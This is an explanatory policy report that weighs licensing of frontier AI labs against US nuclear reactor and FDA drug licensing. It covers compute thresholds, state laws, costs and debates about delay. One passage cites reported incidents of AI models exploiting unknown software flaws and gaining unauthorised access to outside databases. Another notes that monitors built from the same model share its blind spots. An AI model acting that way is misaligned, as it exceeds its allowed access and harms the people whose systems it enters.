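# Compulsory Licensing of AI Labs in the United States: Design Options and Prospects of Adoption

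## What a compulsory licence for AI labs would be

A compulsory licence is permission that a government must give before an activity may lawfully begin. American companies need one to run a nuclear reactor, sell a new drug or open a bank. Applied to artificial intelligence, it would make it illegal for an AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, to train or release such a model until officials had agreed. (Patent lawyers use the same phrase for something unrelated: an order that makes a patent holder let others use an invention.)

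As of December 2026, no federal or state statute in the United States requires AI labs to hold a licence. Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework by September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all still proposals. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

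In June 2026 the federal government briefly required an export licence for two of Anthropic's models. Hashim and colleagues describe one of the pending bills, the MONITOR Act, as "in effect formalizing" how the Trump administration already handles new models. If they are right, the country already has something like a de facto licence, in which companies wait for official consent although no statute requires it.

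### Licence, registration, notification, audit and liability

A rule is a licensing requirement if it forbids an activity by default and lets an official refuse applications to carry it out. The milder instruments of AI policy lack at least the power to refuse.

Registration requires a company to put itself on a list. A registrar checks that the form is complete but does not judge whether the company should be in business. New York and Illinois require the largest AI labs to keep current filings with state agencies on their ownership and business, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, another of the three federal bills, would add a public federal registry, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office.

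A notification rule requires a company to tell the government about an event. California gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The lab can keep operating in the meantime.

A mandatory audit obliges a company to let an outsider check its conduct. Illinois requires large AI labs to undergo one. If officials could hold back a model until the auditor was satisfied, the audit would be part of a licence. Without that power, the audit produces information and may lead to embarrassment or a fine.

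Liability applies after harm has occurred. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. A lab facing such suits may well become more careful, but it still decides how careful to be, without needing prior approval.

Some proposals resemble licensing but fall short of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built on a compulsory pre-release test run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Other proposals are licences under another name. The 2023 framework on the website of Senator Blumenthal's office would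 require companies to "register" with an oversight body, but this is a licence because registration is conditional on safety practices, and the framework itself refers to companies "seeking licenses".

### The parts of a licensing scheme

A statute that said only "AI labs need a licence" would leave almost everything open. Its drafters have to settle nine matters:

- The trigger, meaning the fact that brings a company under the law. For AI, most proposals use the amount of computation that goes into training.
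- The object of the licence: one model, one training run, a facility, or the organisation itself. An organisation that needs permission for its conduct as a whole needs an entity licence.
- The licensor, which may be a new agency, an existing department, or a private body to which the government delegates some of the work.
- The standard of proof. "Safe" is too vague to apply; the law has to say what the applicant must show, by what kind of evidence, and how convincingly.
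- The deadline, and what follows if officials miss it. If silence counts as consent, an understaffed agency will let things through unread. If silence counts as refusal, the same agency will hold up the whole industry.
- The conditions that bind the holder afterwards. Blumenthal's framework named risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents.
- Inspection: who may enter, how often, and what they may see.
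- Suspension and revocation: on what grounds, how quickly, and whether a model already in use has to come offline.
- Appeal: to whom, and whether the lab may carry on while it waits.

These choices depend on one another. For instance, revoking a licence does little once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. No regulator could have recalled those copies. A scheme that covers such models has to rely more on the decision before release, or on keeping the weights secure before that.

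### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Every proposal to license AI covers only a small part of it, usually "frontier" models. The word has at least two senses. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a federal approval scheme, uses it for any generally capable model near the state of the art. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model by danger, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Their definition excludes narrow tools, even dangerous ones such as software that designs toxic molecules, because they argue that more targeted rules suit those better.

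Neither definition is precise enough for a statute, as Anderljung and colleagues concede of their own. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition burdens relatively benign models. Lawmakers have mostly relied instead on a measure they can count, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. A compute threshold is the number of operations at which a legal requirement takes effect. California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at 10^26.

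A standard rule of thumb gives the count. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. So:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, a little under the threshold of 10^26. With 40 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and the law would apply. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach 10^26, and a cluster of 25,000 such chips would take 116 days.

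Compute is an attractive trigger for a regulator because a lab can calculate how much it will use before training starts. Capability tests require a trained model, so they can't trigger a rule that applies before training. Large amounts of compute are also hard to accumulate by accident, which keeps students and small firms outside the rule.

Compute is still only a proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that better data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance, so a fixed compute threshold will miss some models that matter. It can also catch models that pose little danger. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year. At that pace, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold amount will have successors above the threshold in about 20 months, whether or not they are dangerous by the standards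 of their day. The same paper lists the weakness of compute as a filter among its five main obstacles. California requires the definitions to be revisited, which helps only if the revisions keep up.

### Permission to train and permission to release

A government can require a lab to apply for a licence before training a model, before releasing it, or at both points. Anderljung and colleagues described these options in a 2023 white paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licences the same year.

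Under a deployment licence, a lab needs permission to deploy a new frontier model widely, and keeps that permission by showing that it meets safety standards. The authors compare this to drugs, which a company may sell only after proper testing. This is the more familiar type of licence, and it lets the regulator examine a finished model.

A deployment licence would not cover what happens before release. Thieves can steal a model, or staff can leak it, during that time. Labs also try their models out on paid testers and use them inside the company, so "development" already includes a good deal of use. Some models may never go on sale, since a lab might keep one to invent things and sell the inventions. A deployment licence would not cover such a model, however capable. *Certified Safe* includes unsanctioned internal use among its main concerns for the same reason.

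A development licence closes the gap by requiring permission before training. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that it could require adequate security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run, with subsidies to help smaller firms comply. They acknowledge that licences at this stage are less common in other fields, but cite experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens as precedents. They also note that a licence at either stage could attach to the activity or to the company. In practice, a development licence seems bound to attach mainly to the company, because the model does not exist yet and an official can judge only the applicant's plans, security and practices.

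*Certified Safe* combines approval for training and deployment in one process. A lab planning a training run above the compute threshold would first apply for a "Training Authorization", giving details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of its capabilities as training progresses, while the regulator verified its security. The regulator would monitor the training, during which it and the lab would write a "Certification Basis", a list of requirements for lawful release, and the lab would plan experiments to show that each requirement was met. The lab would run these experiments after training. If the results satisfied the requirements, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating where and how the lab could use the model and which safety duties would continue after release.

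Whether this sequence would work depends on how well models can be tested. *Certified Safe* lists two unsolved problems: writing requirements that would guarantee a model's readiness, and devising tests that reliably show each requirement has been met. Anderljung and colleagues described the evaluation methods of 2023 as in the early stages of development. Without good tests, a licensing office could still check a lab's paperwork and security, but it could not say much about the model.

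That is one reason their support for licensing was conditional. They considered it "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive. They also wanted licensing to wait for work on standards and for regulators expert enough not to depend on the companies they supervise. They expected that voluntary certification alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, and saw a supervisor with power to fine violators after the fact as a middle option between certification and licensing.

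The harm part of the condition is closer to being met than it was. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that risks once hypothetical are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents are serious but fall well short of mass casualties. It is harder to judge whether other regulation is inadequate, because that regulation is so new.

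### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating frontier AI developers. California adopted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and amended it the following March to bring it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, defined by revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and governs internal use. A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. New York and Illinois require developers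 to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

None of these is a licence, because no official has to approve anything. A lab writes its own safety framework and may publish its transparency report when it releases the model. Singer and colleagues describe the Californian approach as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get powers to verify the claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that much of the statute codifies what the major companies already said they were doing. A lab can now be fined for breaking its published commitments, but it runs little risk of a fine if it publishes weak ones and keeps them.

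Supporters see this restraint as a merit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Each of the three states also lets a developer meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards instead.

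## Nuclear reactors: licensing a facility and its operator

Nobody in the United States may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency led by five commissioners. Under a system dating from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC judges the site, the design, the company and the people at the controls. The system is very thorough, and President Trump, among others, blames it for stifling the industry.

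### From application to operating licence

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a 345-megawatt reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor will use liquid sodium as coolant, whereas every operating American plant uses water. The company chose the older of the NRC's licensing routes, Part 50, which requires a construction permit first and an operating licence later. According to the think tank Third Way, 98% of the country's operating plants got their licences this way.

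The core of an application is a Safety Analysis Report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, this report describes the design and the site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and shows which features would prevent them or limit the damage. The applicant must also assess the plant's environmental impact. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review, a step that took two months in TerraPower's case. They then examine factors including earthquake risk, the surrounding population, emergency plans and the company's technical competence. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the commissioners its own opinion. The law also requires a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, and opponents can ask to take part as full parties.

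On 4 March 2026, the commissioners authorised a construction permit for TerraPower's plant, the first commercial reactor they had approved for construction in nearly a decade (NRC, 2026). Construction officially began that April (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). Before it can run the plant, TerraPower must submit a final safety report, with the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures, and obtain a separate operating licence. At that stage, the NRC holds a hearing only if someone whose interests are affected requests one.

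Requiring separate permissions to build and operate a reactor creates a financial risk for whoever funds it. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Licensing*, points out that opponents could contest each step in legal proceedings, so a utility could finish a reactor and then fail to get permission to use it. Something close to this happened at Shoreham on Long Island, where the utility completed a reactor in the 1980s. The county and state governments refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never entered commercial operation.

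In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, the combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation before building starts. The applicant supplies nearly all the information up front, along with a list of inspections and tests and the criteria for passing them. The company may operate the finished plant only after the NRC has verified that those criteria are met. Most of the argument takes place before most of the spending, because opponents can get a hearing at that late point only by showing that the company has missed, or will miss, one of the criteria.

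A company can settle some questions about site and design even earlier. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years, and a design certification approves a standard reactor design for 15. Certification gives the developer certainty because the NRC can then order changes only if the design broke the rules in force when it was certified or if public safety requires them.

### Operators, inspectors and shutdown orders

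Each reactor operator needs a personal licence from the NRC, separate from the company's. Applicants must pass a written examination and a practical test. The licence lasts six years, during which the holder must keep passing requalification tests. The NRC also stations full-time resident inspectors at operating plants, and they can enter the control room unannounced.

If an inspector finds a serious problem, the NRC can fine the company, change the terms of its licence or order it to shut down the reactor. The NRC can make an order effective immediately when this is necessary for safety, and the company can contest it afterwards. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors had not malfunctioned, but the plant stayed shut for about two years while the utility replaced managers and retrained staff.

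### Turning "safe enough" into a number

The NRC applies a qualitative legal test, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Since the 1970s, engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to quantify it. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. They multiply each event's frequency by the chance that every safety system in its path fails, then add up the results. One result is the core-damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year of operation in which the fuel overheats enough to be damaged. The NRC's benchmark of one such accident in 10,000 years is a goal, not a legal limit.

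Take an invented plant that loses its connection to the electricity grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It then depends on two diesel generators, each of which fails 5% of the time. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to restore power, and 20% of the time they don't manage it and the core overheats. The frequency of this accident is:

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.5 × 10^-5 per year

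Suppose core damage can otherwise occur only if a cooling pipe breaks, which happens once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling system then fails, which happens one time in 200. That adds 0.001 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-6 per year. The total is 2 × 10^-5 per year, or one accident in 50,000 years, which is one-fifth of the benchmark rate.

This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel, disables both. The chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%, and the plant's core-damage frequency quadruples to about 8 × 10^-5, which uses up nearly all the margin. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once.

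Many of the inputs are reliable because utilities have tested pumps, valves and diesel generators for decades and recorded the failures. Estimates for extreme earthquakes and human error rely far more on judgement, so the final figure is less precise than it looks. It still helps a regulator see which parts of a design matter most.

Even the NRC has had trouble using risk estimates to focus its reviews. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes the agency's work on a small reactor from NuScale Power. Staff were still settling the risk figures with NuScale while colleagues reviewed the rest of the application. Some reviewers did not know how much their part mattered to the overall risk, and may have spent too much effort on minor points.

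### What a reactor licence costs

NuScale applied for a design certification in December 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, on its planned 42-month schedule, and Fortune (2023) reported the final certification rule in January 2023. The process took six years, and the certificate did not by itself allow anyone to build a plant.

NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour developing the information for its design certification application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The application ran to 12,000 pages, with 2 million more pages of supporting material for NRC audits. The review took over 250,000 hours of NRC staff time and cost NuScale around $70 million in fees, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*. The fees were about a seventh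 of what NuScale spent preparing the application. It is hard to say how much of the $500 million was due to licensing, since NuScale would have had to engineer its reactor anyway.

NuScale's review was at the expensive end. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives staff hours for past reviews, and multiplying them by the 2024 rate of $317 an hour gives a rough price for each type:

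| Type of review | Range of staff hours | Average | Average cost at $317 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 14,626–64,940 | 29,104 | $9.2 million |
| Combined licence | 44,269–178,160 | 89,261 | $28.3 million |
| Design certification | 108,000–257,104 | 179,395 | $56.9 million |

Outside contractors added about $5 million to the average combined licence.

Both NuScale and the NRC contributed to the length of NuScale's review. The company filed before completing the required piping design, and tests during the review led it to change the valves of its emergency cooling system. As a result, reviewers had to revisit work they had already done. NuScale complained that requirements had grown steadily from one applicant to the next without anyone asking whether the additions improved safety. It wanted a formal way to appeal staff interpretations. The NRC replied that applicants could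 already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

TerraPower's application moved faster, after what the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* describes as years of preparatory work with the agency. The NRC planned a 27-month review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*, and its staff finished the technical part in under 18 months. The permit came two years after the application and five months before the original target. TerraPower still needs an operating licence, so it is too early to tell whether the whole process has become quick.

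### The changes of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have both pushed the NRC to license faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. It also created a lower hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors, which the NRC (2026) set at $154 for fiscal year 2026, compared with the standard rate of $337. A review that took 250,000 hours, as NuScale's did, would cost about $39 million at the lower rate and $84 million at the standard one.

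In May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It called for a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. Caps on the NRC's hourly fees would enforce these deadlines. This is an unusual penalty for delay, because the agency loses fee income but the applicant still has no licence. The order also directed the NRC to cut staff, shrink its advisory committee's role and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

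Several rules followed in 2026:

- In March, the NRC issued Part 53, an optional licensing route for any type of reactor. The NRC (2026) explained that the older Part 50 assumed water-cooled designs, so developers of other types had to seek exemptions. Developers get more freedom under Part 53, but have to build robust risk models in return, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.
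- In June, the agency adopted the fee caps. It left the fixed deadlines to a later rule, as the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) notes.
- In October, it allowed applicants to rely on reactor tests that the Energy or War Department had authorised. It also set schedules meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year, where they had often taken several, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
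- In November, it confined the advisory committee to novel and safety-significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported.

A much larger revision was still a proposal in the summer. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page draft that may be the most consequential in a generation.

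It is too early to tell whether the faster system is equally safe, because no reactor has yet gone through all of it. The NRC also has fewer people to run it. Its 2026 fee rule budgeted for about 121 fewer full-time staff on direct regulatory work, mainly because of resignations. That loss is the main reason the standard hourly rate went up.

### Did licensing stop American nuclear construction?

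According to the executive order, between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that utilities went on to complete, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC, which he said tried to shield Americans from remote risks without regard for the downsides of doing so, and profited from delay because it charged by the hour.

The point about fees is weaker than it sounds, because the NRC must by law recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, and it collects whatever hourly fees don't cover through annual charges on existing licence holders. In 2026 it expected $188 million from hourly fees and $631 million from annual charges. A slow review therefore mostly shifts costs from existing licence holders to the applicant, and does little to raise the agency's total revenue.

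The wider charge has more substance. The contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory, a federal nuclear lab, considers licensing a significant share of the time and cost of developing a new reactor. Shoreham shows that the process could keep a finished plant from operating commercially. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC also required changes to plants already under construction, which meant redesign and rework. The agency cut nine months from TerraPower's technical review under political pressure, so some of its earlier slowness was probably avoidable.

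But the market for reactors had collapsed before Three Mile Island. After the oil shock of 1973, growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to less than half that, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. According to an older NRC brochure, about 100 plants began licensing but never completed it, for various reasons. Many of their owners no longer needed the power.

Interest rates rose too, and GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that nuclear companies rely heavily on borrowing. A plant that costs $5 billion before interest, paid in equal instalments at the end of each year, would cost $5.5 billion in total if built over five years at 5% interest. It would cost $6.3 billion over ten years at the same rate, $6.1 billion over five years at 10%, and $8 billion over ten years at 10%. Delay and high interest rates together add much more to the total than the sum of their separate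 effects, which is one reason historians can't neatly divide the blame between regulators and bankers.

The revival of the 2000s offers a cleaner test, because the NRC approved the new reactors. By 2022 it had completed combined-licence reviews for 14 units. Only four reached construction, according to *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors* by Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power. Owners abandoned two of those in South Carolina after spending nearly $10 billion. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, at more than double the original estimate of $14 billion. Unfinished designs, faulty prefabricated parts and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse, all contributed to these problems. Cheap natural gas and flat demand explain why nobody started the other ten units better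 than a lack of permits does.

NuScale's experience was similar. A group of Utah utilities planned to build the first plant using its design, but NuScale and the utilities cancelled the project in November 2023, ten months after the certification rule, because the expected price of the plant's power had risen and too few buyers had signed up.

Defenders of the order can fairly reply that safety rules raise the cost of building a plant as well as licensing it, so a company may hold a permit and still find the plant unaffordable because of regulation. The licensed units that were never built don't rule this out. On balance, licensing made American reactors slower and more expensive to build and probably ended a few projects. But the claim that licensing alone stopped construction does not fit a period in which companies held licences and chose not to build.

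### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few applicants and very large sites. *Certified Safe* predicted that few models would need approval because training them costs so much. A regulator could therefore know every applicant well and keep resident inspectors at each lab. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the NRC as a model for accident prevention in particular. The NRC's rules require safety features in the plant itself, and the paper suggests equivalents for AI, such as isolating a model from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights out.

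The timetable for licensing reactors suits frontier models poorly. Eighteen months is quick for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier model can be out of date by then. Labs also keep adjusting their models before and after release, and NuScale's case shows how much work a regulator has to repeat when a design changes during the review.

Risk calculation is the part of nuclear licensing that transfers least well to AI. A nuclear engineer can multiply failure rates because the parts are standard, the records are long and the physics is well understood. AI models have no comparable records, and a new model may not fail in the same ways as the last one. People also attack models on purpose, so the chance of failure depends on how hard they try. Safeguards can also fail together. If a lab uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both have the same weights and may well have the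 same blind spots. An AI licensing office could demand a safety report, post inspectors and order a shutdown much as the NRC does, but it could not yet ask for a credible equivalent of the core-damage frequency. It would have to judge applications on tests and argument.

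## New drugs: approval of each product on trial evidence

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a drug mainly by its results in clinical trials. Nobody can predict from a molecule's structure how often it will, for example, damage the liver, so the company has to test the drug on people under controlled conditions and record the effects. The company may not sell the drug until the FDA accepts the evidence. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), people who want stricter AI regulation cite this regulatory model more than any other.

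### From first dose to application

On 17 July 2026 the FDA approved enlicitide, a Merck pill that lowers LDL, or "bad", cholesterol. Before giving a new compound to people, a company tests it in cells and animals, then files an Investigational New Drug application with the results, the manufacturing method and a plan for the first trial. The trial may start if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days and an ethics board agrees. This first trial involves only a few people, and the FDA can still halt it later.

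Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose. Merck's main phase 2 trial of enlicitide had 381 participants and lasted eight weeks. Phase 3 trials measure benefits and harms in a larger group. Merck's main phase 3 trial enrolled about 2,900 people, and the pill cut LDL cholesterol by more than half over 24 weeks. In a typical phase 3 trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know which they are getting. If the two groups fare differently, the drug is the likely reason.

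Most drugs don't get through. The trade association BIO and its partners followed thousands of them for *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021):

| Stage | Usual number of participants | Share of drugs that move on | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 57.8% | 87 |
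| FDA review | None | 90.6% | 79 |

About 8% of the drugs that enter trials win approval, after ten and a half years on average. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) got 13.8% using different data and a different method. Some of the drugs that didn't win approval worked well enough, but their owners dropped them for commercial reasons. The FDA turns down few of the drugs that reach it, and the requirement to run trials eliminates most of the others years before an official would decide on them.

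### The review and its price

The application contains the trial data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. FDA physicians and statisticians reanalyse the data themselves, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. The agency takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months under standard review (twelve months from submission). Under priority review, which is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, it aims to decide within six months (eight from submission).

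If the FDA misses its target for reviewing a drug, the company still cannot sell it. Under the 1938 drug law, the agency had only 60 days to refuse a drug, as *Certified Safe* notes, and the drug could go on sale if it did not. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required FDA approval before a drug could be sold and made companies prove that it was effective as well as safe.

Companies pay for much of the FDA's review through fees. An application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and the annual programme fee for approved products is $416,857, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The application fee is about a fifteenth of what NuScale paid the NRC to review its reactor. It is also about 0.5% of the median cost of bringing a new drug to market, which Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) put at $985 million, including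 failures and the cost of capital.

Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and the current term ends in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The AI Now Institute accepts that the fees keep reviews well funded, but objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. An AI licensing office funded the same way would depend on fees from far fewer companies.

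### After approval

Approval covers a particular use and dose, which the label states along with the known risks. The company may advertise the drug only for that use, although doctors can prescribe it for others. Merck won approval for enlicitide to lower cholesterol while it was still running a trial, with more than 14,500 participants, of whether the pill also prevents heart attacks and strokes.

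Even a large trial misses rare harms. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000. The chance that it never appears among 3,000 people taking the drug is:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A side effect that affects one in 1,000 patients will harm 10,000 people if ten million take the drug. For this reason, companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and the agency has had the power since 2007 to order new studies and label changes. These checks can be slow. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

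Removing a drug against its maker's wishes is harder still. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on limited evidence. In 2019 a larger trial found no benefit, and in 2020 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug, but it stayed on the market until 2023 while the company fought the decision. *Certified Safe* notes that almost all recalls are voluntary, since a company that keeps selling a dangerous drug risks its reputation and a lot of money. According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on sale.

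### Why the system works

Before a drug is approved, the company has to show that it is safe enough and effective; the FDA doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. The company loses sales every month that it fails to show this, so it has a strong reason to answer the agency's questions. A large company might treat a fine as a business expense, but it can't do that when it is barred from selling the drug. The AI Now Institute considers control of market entry the main source of the FDA's power, and adds that doctors and insurers provide a second check because they can decline to prescribe or pay for an approved drug.

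The gate would be arbitrary if nobody agreed on what counts as proof. In medicine the accepted proof is the randomised trial, and its error rates are known in advance. Suppose that half of 100 drugs entering phase 3 really work, and that a trial recognises 90% of the working drugs but also passes 2.5% of the useless ones. One trial would let through 45 working drugs and about one useless drug. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, though since 1997 it has been able to accept one with supporting evidence. A second trial changes the result to:

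- working drugs: 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 40
- useless drugs: 50 × 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.03

So the second trial keeps out roughly four or five good drugs for each useless one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a useless drug does and how badly patients need the good ones. Economists have argued about it for half a century.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman started the argument with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 amendments. He built a statistical model relating the yearly number of new drugs before 1962 to the size of the market. The model predicted that, without the amendments, about 41 new drugs a year would have been introduced during the rest of the 1960s. The actual number was about 16.

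The lost drugs might have been worthless, so Peltzman also looked at sales. He reasoned that doctors learn to stop prescribing drugs that don't work. If the amendments had kept out many such drugs, sales of drugs introduced after 1962 should have held up better than sales of earlier ones had. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

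Both halves of the study have problems. The number of new drugs peaked in 1959 and was already falling when Congress passed the law. It also fell in countries without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, compared with about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but explains much less than the whole decline.

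The sales test assumes that doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients recover anyway. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated how much money and treatment time the old system wasted.

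The charge of delay was better supported. Wardell (1973) found that many useful drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a gap that became known as the drug lag. It closed after 1992, when Congress introduced user fees and the FDA hired more reviewers. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the agency's first review took a median of 303 days in the 2000s, compared with 366 in the European Union and 352 in Canada.

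Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that this acceleration saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in that period and later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. Yet Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than those approved at other times. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, the danger comes from rushing to meet a deadline. Extra staff can shorten a review without that risk.

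The harm that trials have prevented is harder to count, because a drug that fails never reaches the public, but a few trials give some idea of it. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as intended, but in a trial of 15,000 people that was stopped early, in 2006, 93 patients taking it died, against 59 in the comparison group. Without the trial, millions might have taken the drug because of its effect on cholesterol. Pfizer might have run the trial even if the law had not required it, but before 1962 few companies ran trials this demanding.

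These studies support requiring trials much more than they support any particular amount of proof. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the usual 2.5% limit on false positives is slightly too lenient for some milder diseases and far too strict for a disease like pancreatic cancer, where a limit of roughly 25% would serve patients better. A single standard for all frontier models would probably also be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

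### The fast reviews of 2025 and 2026

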